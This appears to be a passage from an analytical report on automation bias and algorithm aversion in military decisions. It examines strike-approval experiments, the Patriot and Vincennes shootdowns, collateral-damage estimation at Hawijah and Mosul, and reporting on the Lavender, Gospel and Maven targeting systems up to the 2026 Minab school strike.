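Officers who approve fewer strikes when the recommendation comes from an AI rather than a human analyst are also not necessarily making a mistake. An officer can ask an analyst where a report came from and whether anybody has seen children in the building, but he can only accept or refuse an unexplained recommendation from an AI. If his doubts disappear when he can see the underlying information, as they apparently did in the second experiment, they may have been more about the missing information than about machines. His caution would be algorithm aversion only if the AI's unexplained advice was at least as good as the analyst's.

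### Why the results differ

The results probably differ partly because the cautious choice was not the same in each experiment. In the Army's convoy experiment with RoboLeader, accepting a detour was the safe choice, and people accepted too many. In the Israeli study, approving the recommendation meant killing somebody and perhaps civilians nearby, so refusing was safer, at least for the people near the target. An officer trying to avoid a disaster could therefore look over-trusting in the convoy experiment and averse to AI in the targeting one.

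When officers reject the software's advice to strike, it is hard to tell aversion to AI from reluctance to approve a strike on thin evidence. Researchers could distinguish the two by having the software advise against some strikes. If officers dislike taking advice from AI, they should also be less willing to cancel a strike on its advice than on a human analyst's. If they are mainly trying to avoid killing civilians, they should readily accept its advice to hold fire, even when that advice is wrong.

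People's ability to judge for themselves probably matters as well. Civilians who could barely identify the aircraft deferred to the AI more often than cadets who could identify it. The Australian trainees had a direct view of the person they might shoot, and the labels had no measurable effect on them. Both results fit the broader finding that people rely on a machine more when its output is hard to check. But the people in the camera clips would have been safer if the trainees had been less confident, so a clear view does not guarantee that people will rely on a machine the right amount.

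The role of stakes is less certain. Shereshevsky argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines in high-risk settings, and the stronger aversion in cases of high collateral damage supports him. However, higher expected harm is also a good reason to demand better evidence from any source. The stakes in all of these experiments were also imaginary. In a war, an officer may believe that refusing a strike will let an enemy kill his own soldiers, but refusing one in a survey has no such consequence.

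The experiments were also short. Students made two choices about Tomahawk missiles, cadets made ten identifications, and the Australian trainees watched 12 clips. Complacency usually takes much longer to develop. Shereshevsky gives the example of a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. An officer who reviewed all 50 in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each. His behaviour on the first day might resemble the Israeli results, but those results are weak evidence of what he would do after three months.

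The effect of military experience is harder to judge because none of these studies gave students and experienced officers the same targeting task at the same time. The West Point comparison comes closest, but it involved cadets, most of whom had never served in a war, and it doesn't separate the effect of their training from that of their skill at identifying aircraft. The researchers recommend repeating it with non-commissioned officers and mid- or late-career officers. That would be worth doing if everybody first practised until they were equally good at the task, and if the researchers counted acceptance and rejection only when the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer.

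## Investigations of air-defence shootdowns

Air-defence crews make judgements similar to those in the targeting experiments, but with real missiles and often in a minute or less. In the 2003 Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Writers on automation bias often cite these cases as examples, but the records support that explanation less well than these writers suggest.

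All three crews used some form of identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station or ship sends a coded radio query and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. A correct reply in a secret code is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may have broken.

### The Tornado

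Tornado ZG710 was returning from a mission over Iraq in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, and had just begun descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight towards it. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and did so after getting no answer to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query.

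The symbol was wrong because the software's criteria were too broad. Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

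The crew had few ways to check the symbol. Its equipment for sending encrypted IFF queries (Mode 4) was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board counted both problems as contributory factors, although if the whole transponder had lost power, the missing codes would have made no difference to this aircraft.

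Other units might have recognised the Tornado, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore had no wider picture of the air traffic. The board thought that such a picture would have made the crew more likely to identify the aircraft as friendly.

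The rules also left the crew little room to doubt the display. They allowed the battery to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, and the board found them not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. Once the symbol appeared and the IFF query failed, following the rules led to much the same action as trusting the display.

The crew also deferred to the system, but the Army had trained them to do so. According to the board, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little about false alarms. The board also found that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The crew could not have known that, and if the symbol had been correct, they might have died waiting.

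The crew had a general reason for doubt, because coalition aircraft were flying back to Kuwait from Iraq, but they apparently had no evidence that this object was one of them. The case that the crew showed automation bias is therefore weak. A much stronger case is that the Army relied too heavily on a classification it had not adapted to this war.

The official accounts differ in emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports US Central Command's finding that the crew had followed its procedures and rules, and that the transponder failure led to the misidentification. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot or how the Army used it.

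### The F/A-18

The second shootdown came less than two weeks later, partly because of a precaution that commanders took after the first. The most detailed account is *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and studied both incidents for the Army.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After the Tornado incident, commanders apparently wanted another check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire.

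Interference between radars later produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the director only wanted them prepared, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. When the interceptor reached the area, it searched for its target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18, which happened to be there.

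The false track was a technical fault, and the director responded sensibly by preparing to meet a reported ballistic missile. He misjudged what the system would do next, because he either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what "ready" meant in that mode. The standby arrangement was meant to restore human approval, but it made approval look like a preparatory step. More scepticism about the display might have helped him, but separate commands for preparing a launcher and permitting it to fire would have addressed the problem directly.

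It is harder to judge whether anyone deferred too much after the launch. An Army board concluded that the director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and calls the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias. He does not describe the evidence or say how many seconds the director had, and settling the dispute would require both.

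Kahn and colleagues treat the Patriot incidents as automation bias that the Army had built into its organisation. They note that in some incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. That may describe the Tornado incident, but it does not match Hawley's account of the F/A-18. The difference matters because approving a bad recommendation and accidentally starting an automatic launch need different remedies.

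### How the Army came to trust Patriot

The organisational argument is stronger than the argument about either crew. According to Hawley, Patriot's engineers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders would have tolerated a high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war, but Patriot worked at lower altitudes, in cluttered airspace where classification errors were much more likely.

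When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told units not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because the missiles left too little time for direct human control. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. Hawley says the Army came home over-confident and then cut its crews' training and experience level. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

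This was over-reliance even though each crew may have behaved reasonably. The Army had years to act on evidence from its own tests and near misses that Patriot could misidentify tracks, whereas a crew had only a symbol on the screen and one minute to decide. Kahn and colleagues add that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found fault with its operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software.

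### What the Vincennes's computers held

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both civilian and military aircraft used. The flight was bound for Dubai and 27 minutes late. It flew straight towards the ship and did not answer repeated radio warnings. Two missiles hit it seven minutes after take-off.

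The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the inquiry by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and comments by his superiors. Fogarty's team had data tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system, which combines powerful radar with computers that can track many targets at once. The tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it. Several members of the crew remembered it coming down:

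| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude Aegis recorded (feet) | Altitude a crew member recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10, at launch | 12,950 | 7,800 |
| 8, at impact | 13,500 | 7,000 |

The recollections come from different people, and others remembered correctly. Some of the crew were also using the right figures at the time. The ship's radio warnings to the aircraft gave its altitude as 7,000 feet, then 9,000, then 10,000. In the minute of the launch, the Vincennes reported 12,500 feet.

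The IFF evidence is less clear. Aegis associated only one IFF code with the airliner, the Mode III code that air traffic control had assigned. But an operator with a separate IFF display briefly saw a Mode II code that American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. He had set the equipment to query the area around Bandar Abbas, and it kept querying that area as the airliner moved away. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying signals further than normal, so the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

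The operator announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another operator labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen. Anyone who then looked up saw the wrong identification on a computer display, although a colleague had typed it in. The screen may also have misled the captain, Will Rogers, because it showed the civilian airway as a single line when the airway was 20 miles wide. Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre.

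### Two readings of the Vincennes

Some writers say the Vincennes crew trusted their computer too much. The stray IFF reply gives this reading some support. After the F-14 report, another crew member queried the aircraft again and received only the Mode III code, yet the F-14 label stayed. But the second reply did not rule out a fighter, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed civilian routes. The crew also believed the opposite of what Aegis had recorded about the aircraft's altitude. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

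*What is Human in Judgment?* draws the opposite lesson from the case. It says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this output, which would be a deadly example of algorithm aversion. In their earlier report, Kahn and colleagues also say that the system identified a civilian aircraft, but they say more cautiously that the crew did not seem to recognise the information.

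Aegis did show the aircraft climbing, but the investigation does not support the claim that the system identified it as civilian and the crew rejected that identification. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. An operator assigned the track its first identity, "unknown, assumed enemy".

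Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on his senior air-warfare officer for the air picture. That officer relied on a petty officer who was calling out, with growing urgency, that the aircraft was descending. The correct altitude was on a readout directly in front of the senior officer, but he did not check it. He said later that he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with and found reliable. The investigation does not describe anyone who saw the correct altitude and dismissed it as a computer error.

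This was over-reliance on colleagues, and a poor example of either automation bias or algorithm aversion. Another officer had noticed the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers, the captain, raised a hand to acknowledge him. He therefore heard both the correct interpretation and the wrong one from colleagues, in a noisy room on a ship turning hard enough to throw books off the desks.

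It is still uncertain why the petty officer reported a descent. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, favoured an explanation from the medical team called "scenario fulfillment". A person under stress who is convinced an attack is coming may reject information that doesn't fit and perceive what he expects.

Track numbers may also have caused confusion. The Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474, and the number then changed to 4131. About two minutes before the launch, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds. By then the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Some of the crew remembered the airliner's speed as 445 or 450 knots, when it was about 380. Somebody may therefore have read the wrong aircraft's data, although this doesn't explain the reported descent, because the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet. Crowe wrote that the investigation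 had not satisfactorily explained the mistake about altitude.

Crist and Crowe also disagreed about whether the crew should have caught the error. Crist thought a quick look at the readout would have been enough, and issued a letter of censure to the senior air-warfare officer. Crowe replied that nobody can double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle, and put the time between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire at 20 to 30 seconds. The Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn.

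Crist has the better argument about the air-warfare officer, whose job was to assess the aircraft and who needed only a glance. His argument is much weaker against Rogers, who was also fighting a surface battle. The large screens Rogers used could not show altitude as it changed, and Crowe recommended finding a way to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

Even if the crew had read the data correctly, they might still have shot down the airliner. Crist thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal, while Crowe thought it unlikely to have determined the outcome. An unidentified aircraft from a partly military airfield was still flying toward the ship and ignoring warnings, a year after an Iraqi aircraft had attacked USS Stark. If Crowe is right, the crew's handling of the computer mattered less than it does in either popular interpretation.

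### The Ukrainian airliner

Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 soon after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian investigators said a missile crew had moved its launcher and failed to realign the radar, which made the airliner appear to come from a different direction. They also said the operator fired without approval after a message to his command failed to get through.

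Air-defence crews know that a radar needs realigning after a move, and the requirement for approval gave the operator a reason to wait, but neither changed his decision. According to Iran, he did not realise that his own radar was misaligned. Knowing that misalignment was possible would have helped him much less than knowing it had happened. Iran was investigating its own forces, and Canadian officials complained that its report gave too little evidence for its explanation. The case is therefore weak evidence about why the operator trusted what he saw.

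### What investigations can establish

Recordings are especially valuable in an accident investigation because investigators can check the crew's account against them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first described Flight 655 as diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing, slower and inside the corridor. The Vincennes's report on the day of the shootdown had repeated the crew's figures, including an altitude of 7,800 feet. Without the tapes, investigators might have accepted the crew's account, and the shootdown would look like a reasonable response to an attack.

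Early suspicion of Aegis was no more reliable. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the disaster would discredit the system, until leaked findings put the blame on its operators. The Navy had an interest in that conclusion, and the leader of the technical team also headed the Aegis programme office at the laboratory that analysed the tapes. Still, crew members on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, also remembered the aircraft climbing and read a similar civilian code. The findings about altitude are therefore much better supported than the opinions about who was at fault.

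The tapes preserved the Aegis system's data on the airliner, but investigators could not recover what Rogers and two of his senior officers had displayed on their own consoles. Fogarty's team had to rely largely on memory to establish what the three men saw and how they interpreted it, and the crew's memories of the airliner's altitude had already proved unreliable.

The Sides is a rough comparison for the Vincennes. Some of her crew judged the aircraft to be a civilian flight, and her captain decided that it was no threat. But his reasons included the aircraft's course relative to his ship and the F-14's abilities against ships, so he may not have recognised it as an airliner. The aircraft was not heading for the Sides, which was about 18 miles from the Vincennes. Her crew's better judgement therefore doesn't show that the Vincennes's crew could have done as well.

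Hindsight makes such comparisons harder. People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and the correct signal stands out to them from the competing ones. An investigator reading the Vincennes timeline already knows which reported altitude was correct. A fair test would show the same information, at the same speed, to a crew that did not know the outcome, and would include some cases in which the aircraft was attacking.

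Hawley's account needs the same caution. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about automated air defence, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. The warning deserves credit, especially as the Army ignored it. But a forecast that something of this kind will eventually happen is hard to prove wrong, and Hawley accepts that specialists like him can predict the kinds of errors people will make much better than when or how often they will occur.

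These cases were investigated because they ended in disaster, which is probably the most serious limit on what they can show about automation bias. Hawley counts the two Patriot shootdowns among 11 missile engagements in the war. That proportion is alarming, but it does not show how often crews accepted false identifications. If the system wrongly labelled friendly aircraft as missiles only twice, crews deferred every time, but if it did so 40 times and crews held fire in 38 cases, they caught 95 per cent of the errors. In both scenarios, only the two shootdowns would have led to inquiries like these.

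The Vincennes file contains a small part of the missing record of encounters that ended without a shootdown. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial flights. None ended in a shootdown, so crews did not fire whenever an aircraft looked suspicious. But the figures don't show what the displays indicated each time, or how often crews overruled the displays.

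Commanders who learn mainly from the last disaster may help cause the next one. After the attack on the Stark, the Navy told captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first, and Rogers went to the Gulf with that instruction. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders put Patriot launchers on standby, and the order to reverse this led to the loss of the F/A-18. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this procedure to work. No more arrived during the campaign, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested.

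## Reports on damage-estimate and targeting software in use

Air-defence crews may have only a minute to decide whether to fire, but staff planning a strike on a building often have hours or days, which gives them more chance to question their software and less excuse for failing to. Reports from Iraq, Gaza and Iran describe strikes that killed civilians after staff had relied on a damage estimate or a computer-generated list of targets. In most of these cases, orders and procedures seem to explain more of what happened than trust in the software does. The evidence is patchy, though, because much of it comes from anonymous officials and censored files.

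### How planners estimate civilian harm

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) is the instruction that sets out the American method for estimating collateral damage and the rules on places that US forces must not attack. The Joint Chiefs, the country's most senior officers, have revised it several times. A Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus (2026) cites a July 2024 version. The five-day course qualifies people as estimate analysts through 18.5 hours of lectures and 12 hours of practical exercises.

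An analyst starts with an aim point and a proposed weapon, estimates how far the blast and fragments could cause harm, and then lists the "collateral concerns" inside that area, such as houses and sheds. If no other weapon or angle of attack would spare them, the analyst estimates how many people will be in each building at the time of the strike and how many would die. The trade publication Defense Daily describes planners comparing the effects of several weapons and recommending ways to reduce the harm enough to satisfy the law and the rules of engagement, the orders governing when forces may attack.

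The estimate covers only the harm the weapon itself is expected to do to the people and buildings on the list. It therefore leaves out secondary explosions, passing cars, and a family that nobody knows is sheltering in the basement. An estimate can include a written warning that secondary explosions are possible, but the warning doesn't change the number. The calculation also depends on the target being identified correctly. If planners mistake a school for a naval depot, they can do every step correctly and still get a worthless estimate.

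French doctrine treats the damage estimate as one aid among several. The French armed forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), calls the method "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework". This principle is sensible but hard to follow once a number determines who may approve a strike. US commanders used to have a fixed limit, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, but Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon dropped it from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, told the publication that such limits force officers to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. She is probably right, but a limit also gives planners an incentive to get their estimates below it.

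### Reworking an estimate until it passes

Planners can change an estimate by changing the plan or by changing the assumptions. Suppose a bomb workshop stands near a market hall and four houses. A large bomb would endanger all five buildings, while a small one would endanger only the market hall and the nearest house. By day there are 20 people in the market hall and 2 in each house. At night the hall is empty and each house holds 6. Half of the people in an endangered building would die, and any estimate above 2 deaths has to go to a general. All these figures are invented.

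| Version of the plan | Estimated civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| Large bomb by day | 14 |
| Large bomb at night | 12 |
| Small bomb by day | 11 |
| Small bomb at night | 3 |
| Small bomb at night, nearest house listed as empty | 0 |

Switching to a small bomb at night would save 11 people, which is the method's purpose. Listing the house as empty brings the estimate below the general's threshold but saves nobody. The new estimate is more accurate if the analyst has good evidence that the family has left, but the family may still be there if the analyst was looking for a way to lower the estimate from 3 to 2.

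Staff can also reach a falsely low figure without cheating. Suppose the true expected toll is above the threshold, but each honest reworking has a 20 per cent chance of coming out below it by mistake. If the errors are independent and the staff stop at the first figure that passes, they have a 67 per cent chance of getting one within five attempts. A commander who sees only the final number cannot tell that it was the fifth, so he needs to see the earlier versions and what changed between them.

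The planner in this example is steering the software's output rather than following it, so he isn't showing automation bias. The commander might be, if he accepts the result despite knowing something the estimate left out.

### Hawijah, June 2015

Declassified records complicate the description, given at the start, of the strike on the bomb factory in Hawijah as a likely case of automation bias. *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations*, a heavily censored Army file, describes how the building became a target. American specialists in improvised bombs noted its drive-through warehouses and concluded that Islamic State was using it to make vehicle bombs. Citing four human sources, the CIA agreed that the group probably controlled the site, but noted a risk to the residential neighbourhood next to it. On 28 May 2015 a targeting group approved the site for further development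 as a target, and aircraft bombed it five days later.

The bombs set off a much larger explosion. According to the investigation's executive summary, *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), the explosion destroyed 136 buildings and severely damaged 127 more. The factory reportedly held more than 18,000 kilograms of explosives (The Intercept, 2022).

A rough calculation shows how little planners could learn about that danger from an estimate of the weapon alone. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the explosive's weight, so eight times as much explosive doubles the distance. If the bombs carried 200 kilograms of explosive (an assumed figure) and everything in the factory went off at once, the total weight of explosive was 91 times that in the bombs alone. The damage would have reached about 4.5 times as far and covered about 20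 times the area. The planners may not have known how much explosive the factory held, but they could have repeated the calculation for 1, 5 and 20 tonnes and counted the homes inside each circle.

The Intercept quotes an email in which the chief of targets at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, insisted that his staff had followed the rules and had spent hours reworking the target to make the estimate "executable". This could describe good practice, such as choosing a smaller bomb or a time when fewer people were about. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the air commander, Lieutenant General John Hesterman, said the bomb was relatively small. But with 18,000 kilograms of explosives in the building, halving the assumed bomb load would have reduced the total weight of explosives by only about half of one per cent. The staff worked hard to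 reduce the danger from the bomb itself, which was the part the method measured, but apparently did little about the larger danger from the explosives in the building.

The estimate was therefore more incomplete than wrong, because its scope was too narrow. People did fail to question it, even though everyone involved knew they were bombing a bomb factory and the CIA had mentioned the neighbours. The procedure also did not require them to question it. According to the executive summary, it was "probable" that civilians had died, and the engagement had complied with the law and the rules of engagement. Officers who read that could reasonably conclude that a passing estimate was good enough.

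The procedural explanation has the most support, but the man who wrote the email was defending his own staff. The censored file also doesn't show whether the officer who approved the strike believed the low figure covered the explosives or accepted it only because the rules allowed him to.

### Mosul, March 2017

Six months after Hawijah, the Joint Chiefs issued a new version of their instruction, also called *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). Fifteen months later, the estimate for a strike in Mosul also failed to account for a secondary explosion. US forces had dropped one guided bomb on a building to kill two snipers who were firing on Iraqi troops. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ISIS Explosives Contributed to 105 Civilian Deaths in March Airstrike* reports the military's finding that Islamic State had planted explosives in the building and that the damage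 far exceeded what the bomb alone could have caused.

According to the same investigation, neither the Iraqis nor the Americans knew that 137 civilians were sheltering on the lower floors. IBTimes UK's *Battle for Mosul* quotes its conclusion that US personnel "could not have predicted" this. The ICRC report, however, says that the analysts knew civilians were present. Both accounts can be true if the analysts knew that people still lived in the area but not that so many were in that building. But a planner who knows that families are hiding in basements across a district has reason to distrust an estimate of zero, even without a report about a particular house.

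The official account identifies no specific evidence that this building was mined, so the explosives give no reason to reclassify Mosul as automation bias. If the planners knew that Islamic State was mining many buildings in the city, they should have allowed for the chance that this was one of them, but that would have been only a modest adjustment, and they had troops under fire. However, the military was judging its own conduct, and its claim that the planners "could not have predicted" the explosives is stronger than a claim that they "did not know" about them.

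The repeated gap between estimated and actual deaths is better evidence against the institution. After Hawijah, senior officers knew that leaving secondary explosions out of an estimate could lead to dozens of deaths. Defense Daily quotes a suggestion that the Pentagon recalibrate its method if it systematically underestimates deaths. According to the article, the Pentagon replied that the process is rigorous and that it regularly updates the method with data from strikes. These updates work only if someone counts the dead afterwards, which is difficult from the air.

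### Lavender and Gospel

Planners estimate damage once they have a target. Israel uses two systems earlier in the process, Gospel to propose buildings to attack and Lavender to propose people. Most of what the public knows about them comes from anonymous intelligence officers who spoke to the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2023 and 2024. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, repeats some of the officers' claims in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). At one stage, Lavender listed 37,000 people because of apparent links to Hamas. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

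The officers also told +972 that the army had checked a sample of the names, found about 90 per cent correct, and then allowed staff to adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. The main remaining check was whether the target was a man, which would catch a woman listed by mistake but not a man who shared a militant's name. At 20 seconds per name, one person could get through the whole list in about 206 hours.

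The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. This reply and the six officers' testimony conflict less than they seem to. If a tool cross-references sources and gives each person a score, the military could call it a database and a tired officer could still use it as a target list. The rules could also require an independent examination that nobody had time to do. The main disagreement is over how officers used the tool in practice, which outsiders can't check without the logs. The six officers' accounts broadly agree and are worth taking seriously, though people who are unhappy with a war are more likely than their colleagues to talk to a journalist about it.

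If the testimony is accurate, an officer who approved a wrong name in 20 seconds usually had no contrary evidence in front of him. His mistake came less from carelessness than from orders that gave him no time to open the file. His superiors had evidence of the error rate and accepted it. They may have misjudged what it meant, but tolerating one wrong name in ten was a policy decision, and it was worse than automation bias because they knew errors would follow.

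The 90 per cent figure is also less useful than it sounds, because the officers said that the army changed the threshold for counting somebody as a Hamas operative. Lowering the threshold adds the names with the weakest evidence. If 95 per cent of the first 20,000 names were correct, and a lower threshold added another 17,000 of which 70 per cent were correct, the number of wrong names would rise from 1,000 to 6,100. Officers who still trusted the list because of a check done before the change would be trusting it more than its accuracy warranted, unless they had been told about the change and given time to respond.

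People also decided how many bystanders the army could kill. The officers told +972 that the limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20 civilians. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Israel's high command had issued an order on 7 October 2023 allowing mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day, but maintained that they were lawful. This later reporting weakens the popular story that an algorithm ran the bombing, because the limit of 20 would have been the same even if Lavender had never made a mistake.

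In the experiment where Israeli personnel were less willing to approve strikes recommended by software, participants had no commander demanding more targets by the evening, so the results do not contradict these reports.

### Maven before the war with Iran

Two American products share the name Maven, and reports often confuse them. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that trains algorithms to find vehicles, people and buildings in images and video. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines those detections with other data on one screen and helps staff prepare targets. An official quoted by Airwars put its capacity at 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Airwars also reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in desert, where the weather can quickly change the landscape.

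A 2019 strike in Syria shows why correctly detecting a vehicle is not enough to justify attacking it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* to describe the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, a farm worker named Barakat, said the vehicle was carrying three men home from an olive press. Two of them died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

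As far as anyone has reported, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Someone then had to decide whether it was a threat during a dangerous night raid, and no published record shows whether the commander treated the detection as evidence of hostility. A person who had spotted the same vehicle through binoculars might have made the same decision. The software may have contributed simply by finding another possible target.

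Shabibi also examined US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software had reduced civilian harm. The article's headline says civilian harm increased when the software arrived, but its subtitle is worded more carefully. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the software from changes in the number of strikes or the rules for approving them, and the military still keeps secret which strikes used Maven.

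The same secrecy makes it hard to judge the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed in Iraq on the night of 2 February 2024, when US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Centcom's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said later that month that computer vision had helped find the targets. Airwars and The Independent identified al-Rawi as a civilian whose death the Pentagon had acknowledged, and obtained the Pentagon's letter of condolence to his brother. They concluded that this appeared to be the first time the US military had acknowledged killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike.

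The evidence for the death is strong, but the evidence that AI was involved is weak. When asked about the strike, a Centcom spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", and then that Centcom had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The first answer may only mean that nobody had checked. Airwars, which has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, says they have not covered the technology used to choose targets.

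Airwars' archive entry, *Civilian Casualties*, says that the military admitted two civilian deaths from that day without specifying whether they were in Iraq or Syria, whereas the later article mentions one. One source listed al-Rawi under a caption about the "martyrs" of two militia brigades, but most sources, including people Airwars interviewed, said he belonged to no armed group.

Even if Maven did find the target, its output may have been correct. Al-Rawi's brother says that the strike hit a parked car and that al-Rawi was standing a few metres away. The car could have been a correct target, and the error could have been a failure to see a pedestrian, whom a damage estimate wouldn't normally include. Nobody has produced evidence that an officer followed a wrong output, or that anybody had reason to doubt one. Until armed forces record when they use these tools, nobody will be able to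 calculate how often the tools mislead them. They could record this, since according to Airwars the US agency that runs Project Maven already puts a standard notice on intelligence products made with AI.

### The school at Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reports that 120 pupils and 36 adults were killed, a total of 156. It reports that 73 of the pupils were boys, although some accounts call it a girls' school. Iranian state media had earlier reported 182 deaths.

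The fullest account of the cause is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US intelligence database still listed it as a Guard facility. Staff fed that record and many others into the Maven Smart System, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had once taken.

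Maven's recommendation was wrong because the record was wrong. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available report shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack the school, and repeats the statement by Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, that people make the final decisions. Both points are fair, but neither rules out automation bias, in which a person makes the decision and the error can come from bad data as easily as from a bad algorithm.

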